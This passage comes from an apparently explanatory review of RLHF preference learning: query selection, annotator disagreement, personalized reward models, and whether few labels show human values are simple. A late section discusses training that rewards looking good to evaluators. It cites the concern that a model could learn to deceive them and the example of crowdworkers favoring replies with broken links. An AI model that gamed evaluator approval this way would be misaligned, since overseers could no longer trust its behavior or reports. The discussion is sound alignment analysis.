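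The projected gain grows with the number of labels because the two fitted curves have different exponents. The gain rises from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million only if the offline method needs 5,000 times as many labels to match a 50-fold increase for the information-directed method. The information-directed method's exponent must then be $\log 5000/\log 50\approx 2.2$ times the offline method's. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

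The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate. But when the trained model and the starting model give the same answer to a prompt, the win rate on that prompt is 50%. If the starting model already gives the best possible answer to a tenth of the prompts, the overall win rate can't exceed 95%. Two curves become nearly flat as they approach such a limit, and one could then need a thousand times as many labels as the other to gain a fraction of a point.

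### Fresher responses and better questions

The tenfold gain comes from two changes together. The information-directed method collects preferences between responses from the current language model instead of the starting one, and it selects which of those responses to compare.

Sampling new responses from the language model as it trains can help even when the pairs are random. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's responses has a quality that people value highly. About 40 such responses will appear in 20,000 random pairs. If training makes the quality a hundred times more common, the next 20,000 pairs will contain about 4,000. New labels also correct the reward model on the kinds of responses the language model has begun to write, where overoptimization would otherwise occur.

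Online RLHF adds fresh responses, continuous updates and the affirmative nudge, and it chooses the language model's training pairs differently, so its gain over offline RLHF can't be credited to fresh responses alone. Comparing online with information-directed RLHF better isolates the effect of choosing questions, because both use fresh responses and differ mainly in which pairs are selected for comparison. The information-directed method also has a larger main head in its reward model, but the researchers report that a larger head didn't help the other methods. They conclude that online learning and well-chosen questions each bring a very large gain.

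*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reports that choosing queries with the help of an uncertainty estimate gave high performance with far fewer queries. The study kept the language model fixed, so fresher responses can't explain this result.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite comparison, with fresh responses in both arms. Their method first selects the prompts on which the language model's responses are least predictable. Among those, it takes the response pairs with the largest difference in reward implied by the model's own probabilities. They used DPO to train models of up to 7 billion parameters on labels from AI judges. Selection did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

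Selecting pairs did make training more stable in one case. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned from random pairs to be harmless, some runs badly damaged its general abilities, and selection largely prevented this. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also reports that a rival selection method did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama 2.

Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses are already varied enough for random pairs to work well as training data. DeepMind's result suggests that choosing pairs does help, but its method measures uncertainty with an ensemble and trains a separate reward model. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, so their result doesn't rule out a gain from DeepMind's method.

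A selection method can also choose only among the responses a model happens to write. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on those responses is inefficient when good ones rarely appear by chance. Their method rewards the language model for writing kinds of responses that past comparisons have barely covered.

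### Near-ties or clear winners

Researchers disagree about which pairs are most worth labeling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends near-ties. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend pairs whose two responses differ moderately in score and that together cover a wide range of responses.

The Bradley–Terry model helps reconcile the two. Suppose a response's score is a weight $\theta$ times a single feature, such as how much of a post a summary covers. If two responses differ by $\Delta$ on that feature, people choose the first with probability $p=\sigma(\theta\Delta)$. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely one label pins down $\theta$, is

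$$I=\Delta^2\,p(1-p).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest for a tie, but two identical responses also tie, and then $\Delta=0$ and the label gives no information. A label is most informative when the score difference is about 2.4, at which people split 92 to 8. A difference of 0.5 gives only 13% as much information.

Near-ties are valuable when the responses differ in several ways that cancel out, as with the two summaries of the wedding post. It takes many labels on such pairs to show how people weigh coverage against accuracy.

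Other evidence favors pairs with a clear winner. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) drew candidate responses from a fixed pool of 30 language models, so no selection method benefited from fresher responses. A language model judged the selected pairs. The researchers used each resulting dataset to fine-tune a language model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows some of the gains over the untrained starting point, in points on standard benchmarks.

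| How the method chose each pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that were each likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points for language models and 2 points for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison, which is close to DeepMind's method, had no clear benefit for reward models and produced worse language models than choosing pairs at random.

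The harm to the language models probably comes from DPO, which trains the language model directly on the labeled pairs. At DeepMind, the labels train a reward model, and the language model then trains mostly on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses that need no label. The labeled pairs can therefore be hard to judge without weakening the language model's training. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, each labeled pair had to train both the reward model and the language model.

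The reward-model result needs a different explanation. Thirty language models give varied answers, so a random pair is usually informative. Sixteen samples from a single model will include many near-duplicates, like "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", so there is more to gain from choosing pairs selectively. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Selection also reduced the number of labels needed far more for language models than for reward models. Language models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen for large gaps beat those fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models still needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset, only about a third fewer. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar contrast on HH-RLHF, where dropping close pairs improved the language models but hardly changed the reward models' accuracy.

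### More prompts and more labels

Asghari and colleagues contrast their result with *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which they cite as finding that RLHF gains little even from much more preference data. But the plateau in that study came from adding prompts, without any new labels. Hou and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while they trained a language model on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on math and programming tests improved quickly and then leveled off, which they suspect was due to errors in the reward model. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that adding more newly collected prompts even lowered performance, and attributes this to a shortage of good prompts.

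Hou and colleagues found that the reward model itself improved with more data. They used 11,000 math questions with up to 40 sampled solutions each, and tested how well the reward model picked the best of 4 or 64 solutions to new problems. The gain was nearly linear in the number of questions. For the same amount of data, adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question. For example, with 55,000 solutions in total, using five for each of 11,000 questions worked better than using 40 for each of 1,375 questions.

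This suggests that the choice of prompts matters as well as the choice of responses. It doesn't show how much more a model would learn from human preferences, because math solutions are right or wrong. DeepMind's method takes its prompts in random order, and the researchers list choosing them as future work.

### Selection with human annotators

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of DeepMind's result with human annotators. In an earlier test on human labels, Gleave and Irving used an ensemble of reward models to choose among OpenAI's existing summary comparisons, and this worked no better than choosing at random. The models' disagreement was only weakly related to the ensemble's errors, possibly because all the models came from the same pretrained network. DeepMind's 100 heads also share one network, although their fixed random parts are meant to keep them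 different.

Selection could work less well with human annotators than with the simulator, which applies a single set of preferences to every pair. With people, the heads may disagree about a pair because earlier labels came from annotators with different tastes, and one more label from another annotator won't settle the disagreement.

In a direct test, the same annotators would label random pairs in one run and selected pairs in another, with both runs starting from the same language model. At 20,000 labels per run and five minutes per label, the two runs would take about 3,300 hours of labeling. The schedule may be a bigger obstacle than the amount of work, because each run updates the language model after every 64 labels and would have to pause for labeling more than 300 times.

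## What annotators disagree about, and whether the ceiling can move

A few more votes will usually settle a disagreement that arose because one annotator misread a response, but if one annotator likes short answers and the other likes long ones, more votes only show how common each preference is. The calculations so far treated both kinds of disagreement as label noise, but they have different remedies, as do disagreements caused by unclear instructions or nearly equal responses.

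| Source of disagreement | Effect of more labels on the same pair | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Slips, such as misreading a response | The votes correct the mistake | More time and better tools |
| Unclear instructions | The votes show the most common interpretation | A guideline that picks one interpretation |
| Near-equal responses | The votes confirm a near-tie | A "no difference" option, or dropping the pair |
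| Lasting differences in taste or values | The votes show the size of each group | Telling the model who is judging |

A reward model should learn lasting differences between annotators if its users differ in the same ways. To tell these sources of disagreement apart, researchers need several annotators to label the same pair, or one annotator to answer the same question twice.

### What divides annotators

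Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and four people compared the responses in each. The full version of HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. (The public version leaves out pairs with high disagreement.)

The researchers called a pair of responses diverging if annotators preferred different ones and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other.

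They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
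| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimate that factors like length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference rather than annotator error.

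The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the table suggests. Three of the researchers labeled the causes of disagreement in 50 pairs from each dataset, and they agreed with each other only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). They also had to infer the causes from the texts, which don't show whether an annotator read hastily. None of the ten categories could therefore record haste, whereas almost any two responses differ in length. The shares would be more convincing if the researchers had done the same analysis on pairs where annotators agreed.

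### Confident scores on split pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't detect which pairs of responses divide people. A model that did would give both responses similar scores. The researchers trained a network to predict HelpSteer2's combined ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most called a tie. When annotators held strong opposing preferences, the average difference was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement on a winner than to the figure for ties.

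On MultiPref, training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote made the reward model less confident even on pairs where annotators agreed. Its average predicted probability for the response it favored fell from 79% to 67% on those pairs. The model still treated split pairs much like agreed ones, although evenly split labels should push it toward scoring the two responses equally.

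The researchers also tested whether a small score difference could identify the strongly split pairs. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection 1. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that predicted a range of possible ratings for each response scored 0.55 to 0.65, but they were no better at predicting choices, since knowing that a pair divides people doesn't help predict which side the next person will take. On MultiPref, the best of them matched 66.4% of labels, compared with 66.3% for the best standard model.

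An even split among annotators can mean that nobody sees much difference, or that two groups have firm opposing preferences. A score difference near zero would fit both cases, but knowing who is judging could help only in the second.

### A stricter procedure in BeaverTails

Clearer instructions can greatly raise agreement. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had about 70 contract annotators judge answers to provocative questions, such as how to steal from a grocery store. At first, annotators judged whether each answer was safe and ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in a single step. Their judgments often differed from the research team's, for instance on whether a factually wrong answer is harmful and how an assistant should discuss gun control. The team rejected every batch for two weeks.

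The team then divided the work into two stages. Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation or financial crime, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. In the second stage, they ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, with the safety labels in view. For harmlessness, they had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one.

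Over two months, the annotators' agreement with the research team rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues credit the two-stage procedure with an increase of about 15%. Other likely contributors were practice, almost daily discussion of questions, and a rule that a batch needed 90% agreement to be accepted.

Some of the change was probably a gain in validity, with labels coming closer to what they were supposed to measure. Whether an answer explains how to launder money is easier to judge correctly than whether it is "harmful". But the guidelines also dictated answers to disputed questions. They classed a strong negative opinion of Trump supporters as unsafe, and a wrong answer about the events of January 6th as safe because the mistake didn't concern safety, law or morality. Annotators who follow such rules agree with the research team, whether or not other people would.

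When annotators agree with the people who wrote the guidelines, their labels could be valid, or they could just be conforming. A better test would show disputed answers to people who have never seen the guidelines and give them time to check the facts. If the new labels are more valid, these people should side with them more often than with the old ones. Ji and colleagues acknowledge the risk of conformity. They didn't require 100% agreement, partly because requiring it could have added more of the research team's biases.

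Annotators also agreed much less than 90% of the time when they had to choose between answers. In the larger release of the data, two annotators agreed 81.7% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62.4% on which answer was more helpful and 60.9% on which was more harmless. The ceiling for helpfulness choices is therefore at most 75% under the bounds derived earlier.

The BeaverTails reward model for helpfulness scored 78.1%, which seems to exceed that bound. But the researchers trained and tested it on a smaller release, in which a single annotator judged each answer and every prompt had at least three answers. If they split the comparisons at random, the training and test data would have shared comparisons from the same rankings. A reward model that has learned that an annotator ranked A above B and B above C can more easily predict that the annotator ranked A above C.

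### How often people repeat their own choices

Asking the same person twice helps separate mistakes and indecision from lasting differences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like a chatbot to use personal details it remembers. Participants compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

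When they judged the same pairs again, they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, so weak preferences are unstable as well as hard for reward models to predict. They could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. If they did so as often as in the whole study (18% of judgments), forced choices would have matched about 77% of the time. With only 75 pairs from ten people, both the 68% and 77% figures could be off by five points or more.

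To see what this implies about taste, let $p_i$ be the chance that person $i$ chooses the first response on a given occasion, and let $p$ be the average of $p_i$ over all annotators. Two independent answers from the same person match with probability $p_i^2+(1-p_i)^2$. The average of $p_i^2$ equals $p^2$ plus the variance of $p_i$ between people, and the same goes for $(1-p_i)^2$. Averaging over people and pairs therefore gives

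$$A_{\text{self}}=A+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)\big],$$

where $A_{\text{self}}$ is how often people repeat their own choices and $A$ is the agreement rate between people. People can't agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves, and the difference between the two rates measures how much their lasting preferences differ.

A proper estimate needs to measure, on the same pairs, how often annotators disagree with each other and how often they contradict themselves. As a rough illustration, the BeaverTails annotators disagreed on helpfulness 38% of the time. If they were as inconsistent as the ten returning participants, that inconsistency would account for 23 to 32 of the 38 percentage points, and lasting differences between annotators for only 6 to 15.

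That is hard to reconcile with the claim that individual preference causes most disagreement, unless each person's preferences also change over time. The same annotator may want detail one day and brevity three days later. Annotators would then still disagree about length, but knowing who is judging would barely help predict their choice.

Careless mistakes seem to be a small part of this inconsistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They were attentive, giving identical responses the maximum rating 46 out of 48 times. But they wavered on fine distinctions. When they saw ordinary pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, they gave the same overall rating in only 16 of 24 cases, with an average change of a third of a point.

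When two responses are nearly equal, such wavering looks like opposing preferences, because annotators who must choose will still pick one. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the two responses in many public preference pairs are paraphrases of each other.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) shows how much a tie option affects measured disagreement. Two people compared sets of AI-generated research ideas and could call them equal. They gave the same verdict 44% of the time and contradicted each other 10% of the time. In the other 46%, one saw a tie and the other didn't. If both had been forced to choose and had picked at random whenever they saw a tie, they would have agreed at most 67% of the time, and disagreements would have been more than three times as common as the actual contradictions.

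### Telling the model who is judging

Lasting differences between people limit a reward model's accuracy only when its input doesn't identify whose choice it is predicting. Suppose half of a chatbot's users always prefer the shorter of two answers and the other half always prefer the longer. Users split evenly on any such pair, so the accuracy ceiling is 50%, however many labels a developer collects. If the model's input includes the user's group, it can predict every choice, which raises the ceiling to 100%. The ceiling formula still applies, but $p$ is now the share within the user's group.

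Personal inconsistency lowers the second figure. If users choose their usual preferred length only 80% of the time, even a model that knows their preferences perfectly can match only 80% of their choices. The bounds on the ceiling for a fully personalized model use $A_{\text{self}}$ instead of $A$. For the returning participants, these bounds are 68% and 80%, or 77% and 87% with the correction for ties.

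Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) explain in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that pooling users' preferences can also stop a reward model from reaching the ceiling that remains. Suppose one third of users rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so a reward model can match the majority on only two of the three pairs. This limits its accuracy to 56%, below the ceiling of 67%.

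Dong and colleagues show that a network that distinguishes more features loses less information but can expose more of these cycles. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, a representation of intermediate size often fitted pooled choices best. A network that processes both responses together can represent a cycle, which may partly explain why the comparison model in *SLiC-HF* beat the one that scored each summary separately.

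### Differences that the response pairs conceal

Annotators' choices can reveal a difference in values only if the responses they compare differ on those values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a chatbot writes only secular replies, religious and secular annotators may well choose the same one. Their agreement rate would be high, and a reward model trained on their choices would never learn that they prefer different kinds of reply.

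The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday requests. Three were written to differ in values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English, and the values in their answers matched those of only 41% of people. In sets of four responses sampled in the usual way, a response reflecting traditional values appeared 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses representing diverse values raised that figure to 60%.

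Deliberately varying the responses had a large effect on training. The researchers fine-tuned language models to favor one set of values at a time, using questions from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and various chatbots. Models trained on ordinary responses beat the original models only about half the time, while those trained on the varied responses won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would satisfy real users with those values.

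More varied responses should lower agreement among annotators, which would lower the ceiling for a pooled model but give a personalized model more to learn. The same researchers released a dataset, Community Alignment, that could test this. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people, and at least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts.

People's own descriptions of what they want also vary. Sepúlveda Coelho (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed 1,500 written answers from PRISM participants in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of participants asked for any other single value. These figures probably exaggerate the differences, since participants may not have mentioned every value they hold. But those who asked for truthfulness also meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion,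 and some unpopular views. Others distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two responses can't express.

### Measured gains from personalization

Evidence that personalized reward models predict real choices better is still limited. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, earlier work on such models relied on simulated disagreements, with researchers deciding what people would differ about and how often. Such a simulation can reproduce the two-group example almost exactly, so large gains in the simulation don't show how much real users' tastes differ.

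*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a larger gain with real users. Its reward model matched 72.8% of participants' choices, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. The new model compares the two responses on about a dozen features, such as how relevant the remembered details are, and learns how much each counts. The researchers tested it on people who weren't in its training data and kept only the 291 pairs with a strong preference.

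All the models could read the user's memories, but only the new model had been trained on choices of this kind, so its gain of 13 or 14 points doesn't measure the value of knowing the user. The new model's feature weights are also the same for everyone, so it can adapt to a user only through that user's memories.

A cleaner test would train the same network twice on the same choices, once with information about who made each choice and once without. PRISM is suitable because it records who made each choice. *PEBS* (2026) provides a starting point. Its pooled reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1,113 participants, matched 64.0% of the choices of 278 others. That was about three points better than a model with half a billion parameters, so some of the remaining error may come from the size of the network.

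Higher accuracy on individual choices may not produce a better chatbot, either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how reward models ranked on two existing personalized tests with how they ranked when used to select responses or train a language model. The rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14, where 0 means no relationship. Correlations for the paper's own test were higher, at 0.26 and 0.37. But all these values are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the rankings covered only six models, and with so few models even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

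### When people agree and reward models fail

Some reward model errors don't come from annotator disagreement. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models for AI-generated video on pairs in which the better video is known in advance. Each pair contains a video and a version made worse by changing a single property. One change cuts the video into six pieces and shuffles them, which leaves every frame intact but ruins the order of events. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of eight changes, and people judged 45 pairs of each kind.

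| How the worse version was made | Best of nine reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling the order of events | 60.8% | 100% |
| Holding frames so that motion stutters | 71.6% | 93% |
| Regenerating the motion between fixed frames | 84.7% | 100% |
| Changing one detail of the prompt | 78.9% | 98% |
| Using fewer generation steps | 80.5% | 84% |
| Using a weaker generator with the same first frame | 76.3% | 98% |
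| Using a weaker generator | 89.6% | 98% |
| Using the weakest generator | 81.6% | 100% |

People beat the best reward model on every change, although the gap for fewer generation steps is within sampling error. The human scores measure agreement with the known answer rather than between people, but because people were right on 96.4% of pairs overall, two such judges would agree on at least 92.8%. So disagreement between people can't explain a reward model's score of 60.8%. Showing the models more frames raised the best score on shuffled videos only to 66.1%.

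Almost everyone notices these flaws, so the benchmark doesn't test the matters of taste that divide annotators in MultiPref. But it does show how a reward model can learn from many human choices and still miss something obvious. In ordinary comparisons, the two videos differ in many ways at once, and a model can often predict the choice without using the order of events. On GenAI-Bench, an existing benchmark of human choices, knowing only which generator made each video is enough to predict 74.1% of the labels.

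Changing the pairs improved results where more labels of the same kind might not have. Li, He and colleagues trained a reward model on 160,000 of their constructed pairs, with no human preference labels. It scored 3.8 points higher on VBench-2.0, a separate video benchmark, than a model built on the same network and trained on a larger set of human comparisons.

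## Whether few labels show that human values are simple

Because reward models learn so much from so few comparisons, it is tempting to conclude that human values are easy to teach to an AI system. The argument has three steps:

1. Reward models come close to human agreement with few comparisons.
2. Whatever a learner picks up from few examples is simple, given what it already knows.
3. Human values are therefore easy to instil in an AI system.

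Beren Millidge defends a version of this in his essay *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He relies more on the reward model's design than on the number of comparisons. The part that produces the score is often a small network or a single layer on top of a large language model, and it works well although developers put little effort into it. He infers that the large model already represents what people value. He argues that people discuss their values constantly, so a model trained on their writing learns those values mostly "for free". He adds that judging an outcome is generally easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one.

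In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose similarly argue that values "cannot be very complex", because almost everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years (quoted in the critique *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*).

### Average accuracy and rare pairs

The first premise is true of many datasets, but a reward model that matches the agreement rate can still be well below the accuracy ceiling. On Chatbot Arena, for example, models that matched about 62% of the votes seemed to have reached the ceiling until another model matched 77%.

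Average accuracy also hides mistakes on rare pairs. Suppose one comparison in 1,000 concerns something serious, such as whether a reply tells a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A reward model that got all of these wrong would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A test on 1,000 comparisons would contain about one such pair and couldn't detect the loss. To measure an accuracy of around 80% on the serious pairs with a standard error of five percentage points, a developer would need 64 of them, which would take about 64,000 comparisons collected at random.

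Developers can seek out such pairs instead, as Anthropic did with its red-teaming data, where good accuracy on everyday requests did not carry over.

One reply in Millidge's essay is that language models already judge whether situations are ethical about as well as people do. A second is that a designer can be conservative and treat any response with an uncertain score as bad. Simulations give this some support, since choosing responses by the lowest of five reward models' scores raised the true reward. But conservatism only helps where the reward model is uncertain, and Anthropic's was sometimes confidently wrong.

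### Simple for a network that already knows a lot

A small number of comparisons can select a complicated set of preferences if pretraining has already supplied the candidates. Similarly, twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one book in a library of a million, however long the book is, because $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million.

The 65,000 comparisons in OpenAI's summarization study contain at most 8 kilobytes of information. The critic who quotes Pope and Belrose guesses that a description of human values would fit in less than a gigabyte. If it filled a gigabyte, those comparisons could supply about one part in 120,000 of it, and the rest would have to come from elsewhere.

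Millidge can accept all this, because he argues that values are easy to learn *after* pretraining. Pope and Belrose come closer to inferring from the small number of labels that values are simple in themselves, and that inference fails. Their argument from children has the same gap. The critic replies that children are born with many human wants. An alien child born wanting to sort pebbles might learn our language from rewards and still want to sort pebbles.

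The single layer that Millidge describes doesn't show that human values are simple without pretraining either, because it depends on the network underneath. Two of Skywork's reward models were trained on the same data but reached very different accuracies because they started from different language models.

Few labels would also be enough to teach the opposite values. If every annotator reversed every choice, reversing the sign of every score would leave the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, so the reward model would need about as many comparisons to learn to prefer the worse responses. Fast learning shows that the network represents the difference between the responses people like and those they dislike, but not that it favors the ones they like.

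### Language models as judges

A more direct check is to ask a language model which response is better without training it on any comparisons. If the model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, training on comparisons mostly selects a judgment the model could already make, so the number of comparisons needed doesn't measure how complex the underlying values are.

Language models judge well when someone gives them the standard to apply. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people checked chatbot responses for violations of specific rules. A language-model judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. The 88.9% comes from only 90 comparisons, so the difference is within sampling error. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports a similar result on 1,994 items that three people each annotated. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.801 between people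 and was 0.806 for GPT-4.5 and 0.798 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Following a written rule is easier than knowing what people prefer without one. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) tested a judge on the quality of arguments, with 288 human participants. The judge matched the majority vote 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed on only 56.0% of pairs. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first is measured against a vote. If every pair were equally contested, a judge that picked the majority preference 72% of the time would match a single person about 58% of the time, slightly more often than another person would. In a fairer test, the researchers left out one participant at a time and compared both that person and the judge with everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of cases.

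Other results depend heavily on which model is the judge. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts gave an overall preference on each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched their majority 75.3% of the time, Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9% and Claude-4-Sonnet 50.0%. Gemini's result is weaker than it looks, because its kappa of 0.27 (compared with 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking) implies that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement.

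The clearest counterexample is *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot responses. People chose one of two responses or called a tie, so random guessing would match about a third of their choices. The best of eight language models matched 48% to 50%, and a majority vote of all eight did no better. A much smaller 8-billion-parameter model beat them after training on human preferences. Voting should have helped if the eight models' mistakes had been independent. They probably made similar mistakes about what these people would tolerate, which training on human comparisons corrected.

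These results don't cleanly test pretraining, because developers have normally trained the judges named in these studies on some kind of human preference data. The judges' agreement with people may therefore come partly from that training. A cleaner test would have a model that had only been pretrained judge the same pairs as the human annotators.

Such a test would also have to control for known weaknesses of language-model judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists several, including a tendency to favor their own writing and sensitivity to the order of the responses. Checking that a judge scores consistently wouldn't be enough, because in one study the paper describes, two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

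On this evidence, the number of comparisons a developer needs depends mostly on how much the language model's existing judgment differs from that of the people it should please. The difference seems small for stated rules and larger for matters like advertising, but in both cases the number of comparisons doesn't show how complex the values are.

### Approval and value

A reward model that predicted every label would still have learned only what people approve of when they compare two responses, and they may approve of things they wouldn't want if they knew more. For instance, Anthropic's crowdworkers chose replies with web links that didn't work, presumably because they wanted reliable sources. A reward model trained on their choices learns to give higher scores to replies with links.

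Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that such feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems grow more capable. They propose modeling what the evaluator believes about the system's behavior. If a developer knows that a crowdworker thought the links worked, the choice is evidence that the worker values sources. Without that knowledge, the choice is equally good evidence that the worker likes the look of links, and collecting more choices of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right.

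One researcher points out in a comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023) that easily learned values don't solve this problem. He agrees that AI systems should be able to imitate human value judgments faithfully. But he argues that if training systematically rewards looking good to evaluators more than being good, a model that starts out with the right idea will still learn the wrong one. The one exception he allows is stopping training before the model learns to deceive its evaluators, though he would want a stronger argument that its good behavior would last.

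Belrose replied to Byrnes in the same discussion that developers have far more control over an AI system than parents have over a child. They can directly adjust the network, test it in many environments and return it to an earlier state. This control helps when a test can reveal the problem. If evaluators can't tell working links from broken ones, they will miss the problem in testing as well as in training.

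*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) describes one way to look for such errors. Researchers show a model choices in which a deeper value and a shallow preference always go together, then test it on choices that separate the two. For example, the preferred reply might always be both honest and formal during training. The test would offer an honest, casual reply and a dishonest, formal one. A model that always followed the deeper value would score 1, and one that always followed the shallow preference would score 0. Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish these two models, because both would predict every training choice.

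### When a more accurate reward model teaches less

The third premise also assumes that what the reward model has learned will carry over to the language model trained with it. The reward model's accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether that will happen.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of the T5 language model to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness. Training these for different numbers of steps produced accuracies of 49% to 69% on relevance, 64% to 77% on factuality and 44% to 70% on completeness. The researchers then ran PPO with each reward model and had independent reward models score the answers. The highest-scoring language models were trained with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones.

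Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, but their evidence for a general rule is weak. The independent reward models were only 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% accurate, hardly better than the best ones they were supposed to check. Training length can also affect how far apart a reward model scores two responses, not just its accuracy. And they picked the best results from many combinations of reward model and training time. If most of these combinations had middling accuracy, one that came out best by luck would probably have middling accuracy too. The study covers one dataset and one reward-model architecture, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

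*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) offers a more precise explanation. If a language model is equally likely to write either of two responses, reinforcement learning shifts its odds toward the better one at a rate proportional to the difference between their scores. A reward model that scores the better response 0.9 higher is just as accurate as one that scores it 0.01 higher, but it shifts the odds 90 times as fast.

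Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across responses that the language model is likely to write:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

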